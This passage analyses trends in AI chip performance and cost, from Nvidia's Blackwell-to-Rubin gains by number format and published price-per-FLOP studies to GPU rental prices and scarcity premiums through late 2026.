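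Manufacturers can keep adding dies to a package, but each one adds to the cost. Splitting a chip into smaller dies saves some money because a defect ruins less silicon. The manufacturing process contributed a factor of 3 in 12 years, and Dally expects less from future processes. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the 2028 fiscal year.

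Dally thinks the easy improvements are gone but that there is still room for "a bunch of doublings". In his 2024 slides, he estimates that better sparsity, number formats and data movement would improve efficiency about another tenfold. At one doubling a year, those gains would be used up in just over three years. The Chip Letter suggests a weaker version of Huang's law, in which AI chips keep improving faster than Moore's law but at a declining rate. Dally's factors fit this version better than a permanent doubling every year, because the two largest came from changes that designers can only partly repeat.

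### The newest generation

Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, which reached full production in 2026, show how much the measured gain now depends on the number format. The table compares them with the Blackwell GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 system, using figures from Nvidia and SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. Speeds are in quadrillions of operations per second, without sparsity.

| Number format | Blackwell | Rubin | Gain |
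|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 10 | 35 | 3.5× |
| 8-bit | 5 | 17.5 | 3.5× |
| 16-bit | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6× |

If the two generations are two years apart, speed doubled in 1.1 years at 4 and 8 bits but would take about three years to double at 16 bits. The gains at 4 and 8 bits came partly from the tensor cores, each of which now does twice as much work per step along one dimension of the matrices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. The remaining factor of 1.75 presumably reflects more cores, the newer 3-nanometre process and a higher clock speed. Blackwell already supported both formats, so none of these gains came from a shorter one. Rubin, like the B200, has two large dies, so this time none of the gain came from adding another die.

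Nvidia advertises a fivefold gain in inference speed for Rubin over Blackwell, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* repeats the figure. It seems to compare Rubin's 4-bit speed with sparsity (50 thousand trillion operations per second) to Blackwell's speed without sparsity. Nvidia's specifications for the GB200 list 40 thousand trillion with sparsity for a pair of Blackwell GPUs, or 20 thousand trillion each. When both speeds include sparsity, the gain is 2.5-fold.

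Nvidia projects that Rubin will need a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell to train a very large model in a month. This fourfold reduction is slightly larger than the 3.5-fold gain in peak speed, so it would require somewhat higher utilisation or other savings. The projection covers one model design, and Nvidia labels it as subject to change.

### Should shorter numbers count as progress?

Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that Huang's law exaggerates progress because it compares speeds in different number formats. In the version they examine, which Nvidia presented in 2024, speed rises from 19 trillion operations per second in 16 bits on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 trillion in 4 bits with sparsity on the B200 of 2024. That is an increase of 138 percent a year, nearly double the highest rate in their own analysis, 73 percent for 16-bit numbers with sparsity. They add that such a trend is a poor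 basis for forecasts because formats cannot keep getting shorter.

Different formats explain only part of the discrepancy. A Blackwell GPU performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, 132 times as many as the P100. This is growth of 84 percent a year over eight years, still well above the 62 percent that Del Sozzo and colleagues find for all of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs on the same basis. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of chips. Nvidia's series has only five chips and begins with the last generation before tensor cores, so it includes the whole jump in speed that tensor cores brought.

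The case for counting shorter formats is that developers use them and so reach a fixed number of operations sooner. DeepSeek did most of the multiplications for its V3 model, released in December 2024, in 8 bits, and Meta reported in 2025 that it was training its largest Llama 4 model in 8 bits. Public evidence for 2026 is thinner because the leading American companies seldom disclose the formats they train in. Rubin's design suggests that Nvidia expects its customers to need short formats far more than 16-bit ones. But the short-format circuits also run trained models, so the design alone cannot show how much frontier training has moved to 8 or 4 bits.

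Even a training run described as 8-bit uses several formats. The V100's matrix instruction already multiplied 16-bit numbers but added up the results in 32 bits, because small rounding errors accumulate over long sums. Nvidia's H100 likewise uses 8-bit numbers only for certain parts of a large language model. Suppose a developer performs 80 percent of the operations in 8 bits and the rest in 16. The average speed is then

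1 / (0.8/s₈ + 0.2/s₁₆)

where s₈ and s₁₆ are the chip's speeds in the two formats. This gives 4.2 thousand trillion operations per second for Blackwell and 10.4 for Rubin at full utilisation, a gain of 2.5 times. The slower fifth of the work takes up more than half of the time on Rubin.

Both sides are right about different uses of the trend. An estimate of developers' past compute should include shorter formats from the time developers adopted them, or it will be too low. A projection should treat each further move to a shorter format as a single step with its own date and size. Del Sozzo and colleagues leave out 8-bit and 4-bit speeds on the grounds that these usually rise in proportion to 16-bit speed. This shortcut was reasonable for most chips up to 2025, but Rubin runs 8-bit operations more than four times as fast as 16-bit ones, compared with twice as fast on Blackwell. A forecast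 based on 16-bit speeds alone would now miss more than half of the improvement available to a developer who trains mainly in 8 bits.

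## Studies of chip specifications and launch prices

A faster chip makes training cheaper only if its price rises by less than its speed. To measure the difference, researchers have compiled catalogues of chips with each one's release date, peak speed and launch price. They divide speed by price and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the result:

ln(FLOP/s per dollar) = a + b × year

A slope of b means annual growth of e^b − 1, so a slope of 0.34 means growth of 40 percent a year. The researchers chose different sets of chips, measures of speed and definitions of price, which is largely why their doubling times range from just under two years to about five.

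### From gaming cards to AI chips

The slowest estimated price declines come from Asya Bergal's *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), published by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. To track the cheapest computation on sale, she fitted her trend line only to the chips with the lowest price per FLOP/s at each date. In 2019 dollars, the launch price of 32-bit computation fell 17 percent a year from late 2007 to early 2020. At that rate, computation per dollar doubles every 3.8 years.

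Bergal then repeated her analysis with 38,138 market prices for 352 GPUs, mostly from online retailers, starting in 2011. These fell only 13 percent a year, for a doubling time of 5.1 years. She considered market prices the better guide to what people paid. They can rise, however, as they did in 2017, when cryptocurrency miners were probably buying up GPUs. When Epoch AI cited her work two years later, it gave a doubling time of 4.4 years, about midway between her two results.

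The launch price of 16-bit computation fell faster, by 26 percent a year from 2014. When Bergal counted the combined multiply-and-add operations that tensor cores perform, it fell by 46 percent a year. She suggested that this might be a "catching up" effect, as designers gave more of each chip's area to 16-bit circuits. Such gains are limited, because designers can reassign the same area only once.

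In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI merged two older catalogues into a list of 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021. Across all 470, 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95 percent confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). It doubled every 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs that researchers had used for well-known machine learning models, and every 2.95 years for the chips that offered the best value in each month. The rest of the market was therefore slowly catching up with the best-value chips. The slower improvement in those chips partly explains why Bergal, who looked only at the cheapest computation, found such slow progress.

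Hobbhahn and Besiroglu recommended the figure of about 2.5 years even for machine learning. They argued that laboratories moved from mid-range chips to the best ones as their budgets grew, which would make the line for machine learning chips steeper even if every type of chip improved at the same rate. They also found no statistically significant difference between the 26 chips and the rest.

A year later, Hobbhahn, Lennart Heim and Gökçe Aydos studied machine learning chips in more detail. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) lists 47 such chips from 2010 to 2023, 33 of them with usable prices, and gives a doubling time of 2.1 years, with a range of 1.6 to 2.9. Google rented out its TPUs but did not sell them, so the researchers estimated purchase prices from rental prices, assuming a 40 percent profit margin. They adjusted all prices for inflation.

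They still measured 32-bit speed without tensor cores, and warned that this was unfair to AI chips. On average, a chip performs about eight times as many 16-bit operations per second on its tensor cores as 32-bit operations on its ordinary circuits. On the H100, the ratio is about 15. The number format can also change which chip looks like the best buy. An AMD gaming card, the Radeon RX 7900 XTX, offered the most 32-bit operations per dollar, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as many 4-bit operations per dollar as the AMD card, according to Epoch AI.

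### Two meanings of 30 percent

Epoch AI's next estimate covers leading data-centre chips. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) estimates that their performance per dollar doubles every 2.6 years, which is equivalent to the annual rate in the title. To get a price for each GPU, Epoch AI divides the price of a complete Nvidia DGX server by its eight GPUs, so each GPU's price includes a share of the server and networking costs. It then adjusts for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry.

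This result, 30 percent annual growth in performance per dollar, means that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by 1 − 1/1.3, or 23 percent, a year. People also quote it as a 30 percent annual fall in cost, but that would require performance per dollar to grow by 43 percent a year. Over ten years, the cost of computation falls by a factor of 14 at 30 percent growth and by a factor of 35 at 43 percent growth.

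In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, a paper on the cost of storing AI-generated images, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a new trend line to the data-centre GPUs in Epoch AI's catalogue. They found that the price per unit of 16-bit speed with tensor cores fell 30 percent a year, so performance per dollar doubled every 1.9 years. When they used the shortest number format that each chip supports, the price fell 41 percent a year.

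### Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025

Del Sozzo and colleagues catalogued only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. They argue that broader catalogues give too much weight to chips that AI developers seldom use. Their list has 102 GPUs, from the Tesla C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025, and they found launch prices for 68. They fitted one set of trends to all the GPUs and another to the fastest GPU of each year. The table shows annual growth, without sparsity or an adjustment for inflation.

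| Quantity | All data-centre GPUs | Fastest GPU of each year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62.3% | 68.7% |
| 32-bit speed | 51.4% | 57.8% |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 22.7% |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 40.8% | about 38% |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 31.3% | about 29% |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 7.8% | 5.6% |

Rising launch prices offset a large part of the gain in speed. For all the GPUs, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.4 years, but 16-bit speed per dollar took two years to double. Over 18 years, growth of 14.8 percent a year multiplies the launch price by 12, and growth of 22.7 percent multiplies it by 40. Individual prices range from $1,300 to $55,000. The fastest chips gained speed more quickly than the rest, but their prices also rose more quickly, so their speed per dollar grew slightly more slowly.

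Prices also explain why Del Sozzo and colleagues nearly agree with Epoch AI on growth in 32-bit speed per dollar (31 and 30 percent) despite very different estimates of growth in speed itself (51 and 28 percent). Data-centre GPUs improved much faster than the wider range of chips that Epoch AI covers, but Nvidia raised their prices enough to cancel nearly all of their advantage in 32-bit speed per dollar.

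### The one-time jump from tensor cores

The 16-bit results still differ, mainly because researchers treat tensor cores differently. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman (2024) found that 16-bit speed grew 36 percent a year, and counted the gains from tensor cores separately. Del Sozzo and colleagues switch to the speed of the tensor cores as soon as a chip has them. They reason that the different circuits share a limited area of silicon, so a designer can remove some of one kind to make room for another. Nvidia did this with the B300, which has far fewer circuits for the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations use.

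This treatment suits a history of what AI developers could buy, but it also includes two one-time changes in the trend. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had no circuits for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit speeds for the older chips. Their series therefore includes the doubling from the switch to 16-bit numbers, although they criticise Huang's law for mixing formats. The second change was the introduction of tensor cores in 2017. Together, the two changes raised 16-bit speed by roughly a factor of ten.

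The measured growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 cost $5,700 and performed 21.2 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which works out to $269 per trillion operations per second. Zheng and colleagues give $92 for the V100 of 2017, the first chip with tensor cores, and about $18 for the B200 of 2024, which they price at $40,000. Speed per dollar grew 40 percent a year from the P100 to the B200, almost exactly the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found. Starting from the V100 instead lowers the rate to 26 percent a year, a doubling every three years, because more than a third of the total improvement, on a logarithmic scale, came in the year between the P100 and the V100.

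A growth rate calculated from only two chips is sensitive to the price of either one. If buyers paid $30,000 for the B200, the rate since the V100 would be 32 percent, still well below 40 percent. A forecaster who extends the 40 percent trend in effect assumes that chip designers will find something as valuable as tensor cores every decade or so.

The 32-bit trend has a similar jump in 2020, when Nvidia's tensor cores began to support a format called TF32. Software can use TF32 in place of ordinary 32-bit numbers, but the tensor cores use only 19 of the 32 bits when they multiply. Del Sozzo and colleagues count TF32 as 32-bit. Epoch AI found that chips are about five times as fast on average with TF32 as with full 32-bit arithmetic.

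Without tensor cores, Nvidia's leading chips have barely improved on this measure. The P100 performed 32-bit operations at half its 16-bit rate, or about 1.9 billion per second per dollar. Epoch AI lists 90 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second for a 2024 Blackwell GPU. At $40,000, that is 2.3 billion per dollar, a gain of about a fifth in eight years. Nearly all of Nvidia's progress since 2016 has come from tensor cores and shorter number formats, so a 32-bit series for these chips would leave out most of the gains for AI developers.

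### Memory bandwidth per dollar

Speed per dollar rose about 470-fold from 2007 to 2025 at the 16-bit rate of Del Sozzo and colleagues. At their rate for memory bandwidth per dollar, 7.8 percent a year, the gain over the same period was less than fourfold. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that a chip can move to and from its main memory each second. The chip needs this data to do any arithmetic, so a calculation that performs I operations for each byte it moves can run no faster than

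min(peak speed, I × memory bandwidth)

In 2007 Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPU needed 4.5 operations per byte to reach its peak speed. Nvidia's recent chips need up to about 300. If a calculation does fewer operations per byte, part of the chip sits idle while it waits for data, a problem engineers call the memory wall.

Memory bandwidth does not limit large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work in training. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations. With 16-bit numbers, the chip has to move 6n² bytes to read the two matrices and write the result, so it performs n/3 operations per byte. For n = 4,096, that is 1,365 operations per byte, far above the threshold of 300.

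A chip running a trained model can fall far short of its peak speed. When a model writes text for a single user, it produces one word or part of a word at a time, and for each one the chip has to read all the weights the model uses. The chip performs only about one operation per byte it reads, so if it needs 300 operations per byte to reach its peak speed, it runs at roughly a three-hundredth of that speed. Companies get around this by serving many users at once, so that the chip uses each weight many times after reading it.

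Memory bandwidth per dollar is therefore a better guide to the cost of running models than to the cost of training them. But training also involves running the model when a developer trains it on text it generates itself, and even training on a fixed body of data includes some steps with few operations per byte. If these kinds of work take up a growing share of training, a forecast based on peak speed will be somewhat too optimistic.

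Shorter number formats reduce the demand on memory bandwidth, since a chip that switches from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers can read four times as many numbers per second from the same memory. Nvidia has also moved to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. This raised bandwidth sharply from 2016, but GPUs with this memory also cost more, so bandwidth per dollar hardly rose. Del Sozzo and colleagues add that a shortage of memory chips may widen the gap further.

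### Why the estimates differ

The table compares the main estimates. "All" in the fourth column means that the trend is an average over every chip in the sample.

| Study | Chips | Speed measured | Chips that set the trend | Dollars | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, launch prices | GPUs of all kinds, 2007–2020 | 32-bit, no tensor cores | Cheapest per FLOP/s | Inflation-adjusted | 3.8 |
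| AI Impacts, market prices | 352 GPUs, 2011–2020 | 32-bit, no tensor cores | Cheapest per FLOP/s | Inflation-adjusted | 5.1 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit, no tensor cores | All | Not specified | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 of these, used for machine learning | 32-bit, no tensor cores | All | Not specified | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 machine learning chips, 2010–2023 | 32-bit, no tensor cores | All | Inflation-adjusted | 2.1 |
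| Rahman, 2024 | Leading data-centre chips | Each format separately | All | Inflation-adjusted | 2.6 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit, tensor cores from 2017 | All | Nominal | 2.0 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same 68 GPUs | 32-bit, tensor cores from 2020 | All | Nominal | 2.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Data-centre GPUs in Epoch AI's catalogue | 16-bit, tensor cores | All | Not specified | 1.9 |

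All the studies except AI Impacts' find a doubling time between 1.9 and 2.6 years. Epoch AI's confidence interval for 26 machine learning chips, 1.5 to 3.1 years, includes that whole range. The difference still matters for the cost of a training run, because any given fall in cost takes more than a third longer with a doubling time of 2.6 years than with one of 1.9.

The true uncertainty is probably larger than the published intervals suggest. A regression normally treats each chip as independent evidence, but many chips in these catalogues are versions of the same design. The 102 GPUs in Del Sozzo and colleagues' catalogue belong to only 12 generations, so the data contain far fewer than 102 independent observations.

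Inflation is a smaller issue, but ignoring it makes the estimates look closer together than they are. If general prices rise 2.5 percent a year, nominal growth of 40.8 percent becomes 44 percent after adjustment, which widens the gap between Rahman's estimate and that of Del Sozzo and colleagues from 11 percentage points to 14.

The 16-bit estimates with tensor cores are the most useful for calculating what past training runs cost, because they reflect the chips and formats that developers used. They are less suitable for projections because they spread the jump of 2016 and 2017 over the whole period. A growth rate of around 30 percent a year is a safer starting point for projecting 16-bit speed per dollar.

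### What launch prices and peak speeds leave out

A launch price is often an estimate. Nvidia usually announces no retail price for its most powerful chips, and large customers negotiate their own deals, so Del Sozzo and colleagues call the launch price "more of a theoretical economic notion". Epoch AI fills in missing prices from news coverage and price archives. The figures can vary even within one paper. Zheng and colleagues put the B200 at $16 per trillion operations per second in their introduction and at $18 later on, a difference of about $4,000 per chip. Errors in the newest prices matter most because the points at either end of a trend line have the most influence on its slope.

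Chips without a known price are left out of the sample, which could bias the trend if they differ from the others. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu checked for this bias using 1,848 GPUs with known speeds. The GPUs with known prices tended to be faster, but speed grew at about the same rate in both groups. This is good evidence against bias for the older and mostly cheaper chips in their sample, but weaker evidence for recent AI chips, which are usually sold through private deals.

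Launch prices also leave out electricity. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of the fastest chips grew 55 percent a year per watt, compared with about 38 percent per dollar. At constant electricity prices, the energy cost of an operation therefore fell faster than the hardware cost, so leaving out electricity slightly understates how fast the total cost fell.

Peak speed is also theoretical, because Nvidia calculates it from a clock speed that the chip can sustain only briefly before it gets too hot. Low utilisation lowers the trend line, but the slope changes only if utilisation changes. If utilisation fell from 50 to 40 percent over ten years, growth of 40.8 percent a year in peak speed per dollar would mean growth of 37.7 percent a year in achieved speed per dollar. Since utilisation seems to have held steady or improved slightly, it is probably a smaller source of error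 for training than prices or number formats.

The trend line also isn't weighted by sales, so a model that hardly anyone bought counts as much as the H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues list 14 models from Nvidia's Kepler generation, which began in 2012, and only four from the two Blackwell generations, though customers have spent vastly more on Blackwell. Epoch AI solved this problem by weighting chips by sales to get its estimate of 49 percent a year for 2023 to 2025, but the data needed for this go back only a few years.

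## What buyers paid for chips and for rented computing time

Epoch AI's sales-weighted estimate covers 24 AI chips and the 12 quarters from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the speed of all the chips sold and divides it by what buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The formula averages across chips, weighting each by its share of spending.

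In constant 2025 dollars, performance per dollar rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 to 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. A trend line fitted to all 12 quarters gives Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent growth a year, while the rate from the first quarter to the last is 40 percent. The two rates differ because growth was uneven, at 6 percent a year until mid-2024 and roughly 100 percent a year after that.

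Epoch AI gives every chip a single price for the whole period except the H100, whose price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Growth therefore comes almost entirely from newer chips taking a larger share of spending. Nvidia's two main Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, first appeared in the sales data in late 2024 and made up 79 percent of spending a year later. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China, offered less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar and lowered the average by about 9 percent in early 2025. A smaller part of the rise came when its sales ended. The 12 quarters include only one full change of chip generation, so the long-run rate is probably more uncertain than Epoch AI's interval of 36 to 66 percent suggests.

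### Why Google's and Amazon's chips look so cheap

Google's TPU v6e provides 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 at its 2025 price, Amazon's Trainium2 provides 4.4 times as much, and Nvidia's GB300 provides 2.3 times as much. Much of the gap between Nvidia's chip and the other two comes from which prices Epoch AI counts. Nvidia sells its chips to other companies, so its prices include a high profit margin. Google and Amazon built their chips mainly to use themselves or to rent out, so Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners.

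An outside buyer would also pay Google a margin. If Google charged 2.5 times its own cost, the TPU v6e would be no better value than the GB300. Google's own cost is still the right price for estimating what Google can afford to train. Using it has little effect on the market average, because the TPU v6e and Trainium2 accounted for only 5 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2025. Leaving them out lowers that quarter's average by about 6 percent.

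Number formats matter more, because multiplying speed by bits removes their effect only if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. On the GB300, going from 8 bits to 4 more than doubles it. The GB300 performs about 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, compared with 10 for the GB200, but is no faster in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's figures for the GB300's price and value imply that Epoch scored the chip on its 4-bit speed. For a developer who trains in 8 or 16 bits, the GB300 offers about 1.6 times as much computing per dollar as the H100, rather than the 2.3 times given by its 4-bit speed. With that correction, growth in computing per dollar from the first quarter to the last drops from 40 to 31 percent a year, close to the roughly 30 percent estimated from launch prices and 16-bit speed.

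The prices also cover only the chip or its module, not the rest of the server. The series ends just before servers became much more expensive in 2026, but rental prices cover that period.

### H100 rents since 2023

Companies rent GPUs by the hour, so the amount of computation a dollar buys at peak speed is

FLOP per dollar = FLOP/s × 3,600 / hourly rent

For an H100 rented at $2 an hour, this is 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic.

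SemiAnalysis publishes the longest public price history. It surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and publishes the middle half of the contract prices they report. It also publishes a composite index, which its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes as a weighted average of prices from cloud companies, marketplaces and, for the H100, the contract survey. The table shows both in dollars per hour, and the last column uses the midpoint of the contract range.

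| Period | One-year contract | Composite index | 16-bit FLOP per dollar, contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | – | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | 6.62 | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 4.77 | 1.5 × 10^18 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 3.91 | 1.8 × 10^18 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.84 | 2.1 × 10^18 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.82 | 2.0 × 10^18 |
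| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.80 | 1.5 × 10^18 |

The midpoint price for one-year H100 contracts fell 44 percent, from $3.05 in the first half of 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. It then rose 38 percent in five months, to $2.35, although most of the industry had expected it to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). H100s had also become hard to find. Half of the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for just 64 H100s, or the similar H200s, had none left, and some customers renewed contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

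Rents kept rising after that. Digital Citizen reported in August that the H100 was approaching $3 an hour, up from just under $2 at the start of the year, and that the B200 had gone from slightly below $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. In mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, up 4.6 percent in 30 days, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

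The B200's rental price rose faster. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian report on the rental market, gives prices from two sources for early December. Ornn, a company that tracks completed rentals, put the B200 at $8.92, up from $6.38 three months earlier. SemiAnalysis put it at $6.62, up from $5.52. Ornn's price is about a third higher and its percentage increase is twice as large, but both sources show a steep rise.

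The October price of $2.74 for an H100 is only about 10% below the midpoint for one-year contracts in early 2023. The exact gap means little because the two prices are for different kinds of rental. But GPUs were scarce in both periods, so comparing them is fairer than comparing a shortage with a glut. Someone renting H100s for 16-bit training in October got hardly more computation per dollar than three and a half years earlier.

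### Why rents rose

Demand grew quickly in early 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the increase to AI agents that carry out long tasks, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, image and video generators, and wider use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. SemiAnalysis believes many would have paid more, because AI tools were worth several times what they cost to use. The firm arranges rentals and sells price data, so it benefits from interest in this market, but its figures from 2023 to 2025 also show long price declines.

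Expensive memory chips helped hold back supply. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices in the first quarter of 2026 were about five times their level a year earlier for DDR5, the standard memory in servers, and four times for LPDDR5, a low-power type. Server makers protected their margins by raising prices more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled purchases because they no longer expected a good return. Expensive memory therefore affected rents both by raising the price of new servers and by reducing how many reached the market.

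Companies that already owned GPUs could charge more without paying any of these higher costs. Normally, a new generation of GPUs limits what they can charge for older ones. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 2.3 times as many as an H100. If B200s were readily available at $4 an hour, a customer who only needed 16-bit arithmetic would have no reason to pay more than about $1.76 an hour for an H100. Once B200s sell out, that limit disappears, and the price of an H100 depends on how much the remaining customers will pay.

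Old chips can also hold their value because customers find new uses for them. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* calculates that the cheapest open-weight model that can do a task costs about a fifth as much to use as a comparable closed one. Running such models on rented hardware lowers the cost further, to between $0.12 and $0.35 per million output tokens (words or parts of words) at full utilisation. Ornn argues that demand for open-weight models supports the value of older GPUs, which companies often write off on the assumption that the next generation makes them obsolete.

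### How large the scarcity premium became

The price gap between short and long contracts gives a rough idea of how much extra renters paid because of scarcity. The financial newsletter *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared what data centre owners earn each year per megawatt of capacity. SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts can power about 24,000 GB300s, or 480 per megawatt, so the figures can be converted into hourly rents.

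| Agreement | Millions of dollars per megawatt-year | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, three to six months | 40 | 9.50 |
| IREN, three years | over 20 | over 4.75 |
| IREN to Nvidia, five years | 18.2–18.7 | 4.35–4.45 |
| Nscale, average of long contracts | 13.5 | 3.20 |
| IREN to Microsoft, five years | 9.7 | 2.30 |
| Cost of building, spread over five years | 8.6–11.4 | 2.05–2.70 |

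On these figures, a customer who commits for a few months pays about four times as much per hour as Microsoft does. The conversion assumes every site runs GB300s, and the companies signed at different times and don't all define a megawatt the same way. Even so, differences this large are hard to explain without scarcity. Microsoft's rate is close to the cost of building the data centre, while the short-term rate is three and a half to five times that cost.

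Customers on short contracts pay a higher rate partly for flexibility, since the owner may not find another customer when the contract ends. That risk cannot explain the whole difference, because long contracts were not always cheaper. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were paying more than the on-demand rate to secure GPUs for longer. Many on-demand prices had probably not risen enough by then to reflect the shortage.

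High rents make buying more attractive. At the October 2025 contract price, an H100 had to be rented out continuously for about 21 months to earn back its $26,000 price, not counting electricity and the rest of the server. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, puts the payback time at about nine months at December 2026 rents. It also says that Nvidia has offered up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers. Guarantees lower those customers' borrowing costs, so the chip's price may overstate what the purchase costs them.

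A developer with enough money can therefore avoid much of the scarcity premium by buying chips or signing a five-year contract, but a university that needs GPUs for three months can't. During a shortage, the gap widens between what the largest developers and everyone else pay for the same computation, so no single price trend can represent both.

### Did rents start falling in November?

In late November 2026 the GPU rental market seemed to be easing. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, reports that SpaceX, which rents out GPUs on a large scale, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Larger customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying about the lower price. Anthropic decided not to renew a lease on some 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, when the going rate was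 $6.53. On Ornn's index, the rental price of the B300 had fallen 24 percent since mid-October, and the prices of the H200 and B200 had fallen 16 and 9 percent since early November.

Contract prices for the B300 and GB300 also fell, dropping 10 percent in November, according to SemiAnalysis data reported in the Chinese news article *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). For most contract lengths, this was the first monthly fall since SemiAnalysis began tracking these chips. SemiAnalysis attributed the fall to new supply. Nvidia and its partners were bringing more than 600 megawatts to market, mostly for contracts of one to three years, and SpaceX was building up to 3 gigawatts. Another 300 megawatts needed new customers after the United States restricted foreign access to the chips. Buyers could now reserve as many as 20,000 GB300s for February 2027, after a year in which five-year contracts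 had absorbed nearly all new chips.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden oversupply. Brokers told the publication that some AI start-ups had rented more servers than they needed.

Other evidence suggests a pause in rental prices more than a collapse. In the week to 28 November, the B300's implied rental price fell 5.7 percent to $10.85, but the B200's rose 4.7 percent to $9.52, and H100 and H200 prices also rose, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Ornn's head of markets told TechCrunch, whose article is the basis for Сизов's report, that the new restrictions had caused a one-time dip. Silicon Data, another index provider, had found no effect on demand. Even after its fall, Ornn's price for the B200 was 40 percent higher than in early September.

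SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs with slower networks but still rising steeply for large, well-connected ones. He has an interest in high rents for large clusters because SpaceX rents them out. But the company was also publicly looking for GB300s to rent for its own models, which suggests that it did not expect prices to drop soon. Frontier training needs tens of thousands of GPUs on a fast network, so a fall in the price of small clusters may do little to make it cheaper.

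Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate from June that shipments of AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Rental prices could fall if demand grows by less than that and data centres can install the chips as fast as they arrive.

### Is a newer chip cheaper per operation?

The next table applies the formula for FLOP per dollar to the most recent prices. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. The last column uses the shortest number format each chip's tensor cores support, which is 8 bits for the H100 and H200 and 4 bits for the B200.

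| Chip and price | Dollars per hour | 16-bit FLOP per dollar | Shortest format, operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, completed rentals, mid-October | 2.74 | 1.30 × 10^18 | 2.6 × 10^18 |
| H100, advertised, mid-October | 3.53 | 1.01 × 10^18 | 2.0 × 10^18 |
| H200, late November | 6.53 | 0.55 × 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^18 |
| B200, SemiAnalysis, early December | 6.62 | 1.22 × 10^18 | 4.9 × 10^18 |
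| B200, Ornn, early December | 8.92 | 0.91 × 10^18 | 3.6 × 10^18 |

In 16-bit arithmetic, the B200 did not clearly offer more computation per dollar than the H100. Compared with an H100 at the completed-rental price, it offered 6 percent less at SemiAnalysis's B200 price and 30 percent less at Ornn's. Compared with an H100 at the advertised price, it offered between 10 percent less and 21 percent more. The B200 offered at least 65 percent more computation per dollar than the H200.

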